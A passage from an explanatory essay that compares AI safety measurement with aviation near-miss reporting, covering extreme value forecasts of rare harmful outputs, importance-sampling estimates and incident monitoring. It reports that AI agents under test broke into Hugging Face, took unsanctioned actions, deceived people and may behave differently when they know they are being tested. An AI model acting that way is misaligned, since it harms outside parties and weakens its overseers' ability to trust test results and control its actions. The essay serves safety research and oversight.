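Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AISI places its own case alongside recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described further cases from two outside testing bodies, including AISI.

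The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but someone trying to prevent a much larger attack would treat it as a near miss, just as a runway excursion can be either a loss or a warning.

The number of known cases depends on how closely people look for them. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and staff noticed three days later through general security monitoring, because the test itself had no monitoring. Records of earlier tests may contain more cases, as the radar data at Washington did. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations, so the number of known cases may rise even if agents have stopped misbehaving. To separate changes in behaviour from changes in detection, analysts should record both when each event happened and when someone found it, and divide the number of events by the number of runs reviewed.

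### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

A developer can test a model on thousands of prompts before release, while users may send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses extreme value theory to forecast rare behaviors at the larger scale from the smaller test. Analysts use the same branch of statistics to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions from miss distances.

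The method relies on the fact that a model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. Every prompt therefore has an elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model refuses a hundred times may have a *p* of one in a million, so a test without any failures still shows how close each prompt came. The steps are:

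1. Estimate *p* for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a *p* of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 1 in 100,000. In base 10, −log *p* has then fallen from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6.

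| Number of prompts | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 780 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 47 |

If the test had measured a risk of 2 in 100,000 for the riskiest of 1,000 prompts, instead of 1 in 100,000, the forecast for a million prompts would be 1 in 180. Doubling that one measurement would more than quadruple the forecast.

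Jones and colleagues tested the extreme value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

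Jones and colleagues tested at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while a release to billions of users could require six or more. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users start asking different things.

### What later studies add

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models. The paper's explanation is that these prompts can include a rare, dangerous kind that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million will probably include none, while ten billion prompts after release will include about 100. A line fitted to the test scores then describes only the ordinary prompts. The same problem arose at Washington,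 where encounters between pilots who could see each other gave little information about encounters between pilots who could not.

One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its worst failures lie on the line used for the forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst risk. Training has to include the rare kind of input, so the approach does not help with kinds that nobody has imagined.

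Another difficulty is estimating *p* in the first place. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, deliberately create an unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers, and correct for how much likelier the unsafe version was to give them:

*estimate = average over all samples of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe model), counting harmless answers as 0*

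Suppose five of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely to come from that model than from the real one. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is then 5 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. Sampling the real model directly would take about 100,000 answers to produce one harmful answer. In practice, Angell and colleagues matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

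They also found that apparent safety depends on how often one asks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording mattered even more. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 19% chance with the worst of 25 paraphrases. By the rule of three, 10,000 safe answers to one wording show that its risk is below 3 in 10,000, but they show almost nothing about other wordings.

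The method requires access to the model's internal workings and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, not on agents working for hours. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the unsafe version by sampling from the original model and repeatedly shifting sampling effort to the partial answers that look most likely to become harmful.

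Estimates of very small probabilities are hard to score because an ordinary measure of error barely distinguishes one in a million from one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that depends on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Bringing near-miss reporting to AI

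Industries such as aviation look for near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They propose common monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases rely on media reports and have no investigators. News stories seldom include enough detail for another developer to avoid the same failure, whereas accident reports usually do.

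Developers already have something like flight data monitoring. Automated classifiers screen user inputs and model outputs, and slower checks review the logs later. An aviation-style indicator could count one type of event, such as an agent's attempts to act outside its authorised scope, per million tasks. Its definition would need to stay fixed, because a new classifier would change the count, just as a new speed limit in the definition of an unstable approach changes the number recorded. The indicator would also miss some events. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

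Language models have an advantage over aviation in exposure, because users send them billions of queries a day. If a service handles a billion conversations a day, three days without a particular failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in a billion conversations, assuming monitors catch every case. If they catch one in ten, the upper limit on the rate is one in 100 million. For failures that are common and easy to detect, a developer could have better statistics within a week than an airline collects in decades.

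### Where the comparison with aviation is weak

This advantage disappears for failures so rare that a model may be replaced before one occurs. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a model with no serious failures in that time could still have an underlying rate of up to six a year. The next model starts a new record, and the developer, like Waymo, must decide how much the old evidence still counts.

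Copies of a model also fail together. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the safety filters of its chatbot Grok, and within hours users across the social network X were sharing antisemitic answers. If reviewers had counted 1,000 such answers, the Poisson model would give an interval of about 940 to 1,064. That interval assumes the answers were independent, but they all came from one update. As with the two 737 MAX crashes, there were far fewer independent events than failures.

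People who want harmful answers also adapt by looking for wordings that work and sharing them, whereas weather does not change in response to a pilot's training. The rate of harmful answers can therefore rise above the one correctly measured at release, even if the model does not change. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts assuming a stable mix of prompts will miss this increase.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and it is unknown whether this makes test results overstate or understate the risk. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, and the evidence so far is mixed. If the agents thought the people they deceived were part of an exercise, they might behave better in real use. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would behave worse in real use, so its test results would understate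 the risk.

The hardest gap to close is calibration, which here means estimating how likely a precursor event is to end in harm. An analyst could estimate the chance that a close encounter at Washington ends in a collision because there had been one collision. AISI's ten runs caused no known harm. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a run causes harm is 26%, which is too high to be reassuring and covers minor damage and disasters alike. Nor can an analyst infer the risk of a disaster from the total number of AI incidents, since the accident pyramid's fixed ratio between minor and serious accidents did not hold even in industries with many deaths to count.

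### Acting on precursors without a rate

Aviation also had to act before it knew how often precursors lead to accidents. Engineers strengthened Concorde's wheels and tyres after the tyre burst at Washington in 1979, before any Concorde had crashed. The FAA had enough data on close encounters to see a problem before the 2025 collision at Washington, although it did not know the exact chance of a collision. AISI likewise did not need to know such a rate before it decided to restrict internet access in its tests and monitor them as they run.

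This reply is strongest where the path from precursor to harm is already known. Criminals and governments have attacked software projects for years, so an agent's attempt to insert malicious code is alarming even without a new theory of how it could cause harm. The reply is weaker for harms that would follow a path nobody has seen, because it is unclear which events are precursors to them.

Precursors also do not show when a remedy is sufficient. After its wheels and tyres were strengthened, Concorde flew for another 20 years with the underside of its wing unprotected. AISI will be able to measure whether its new controls reduce unsanctioned actions in its tests, but it will not be able to tell from that how much risk remains.
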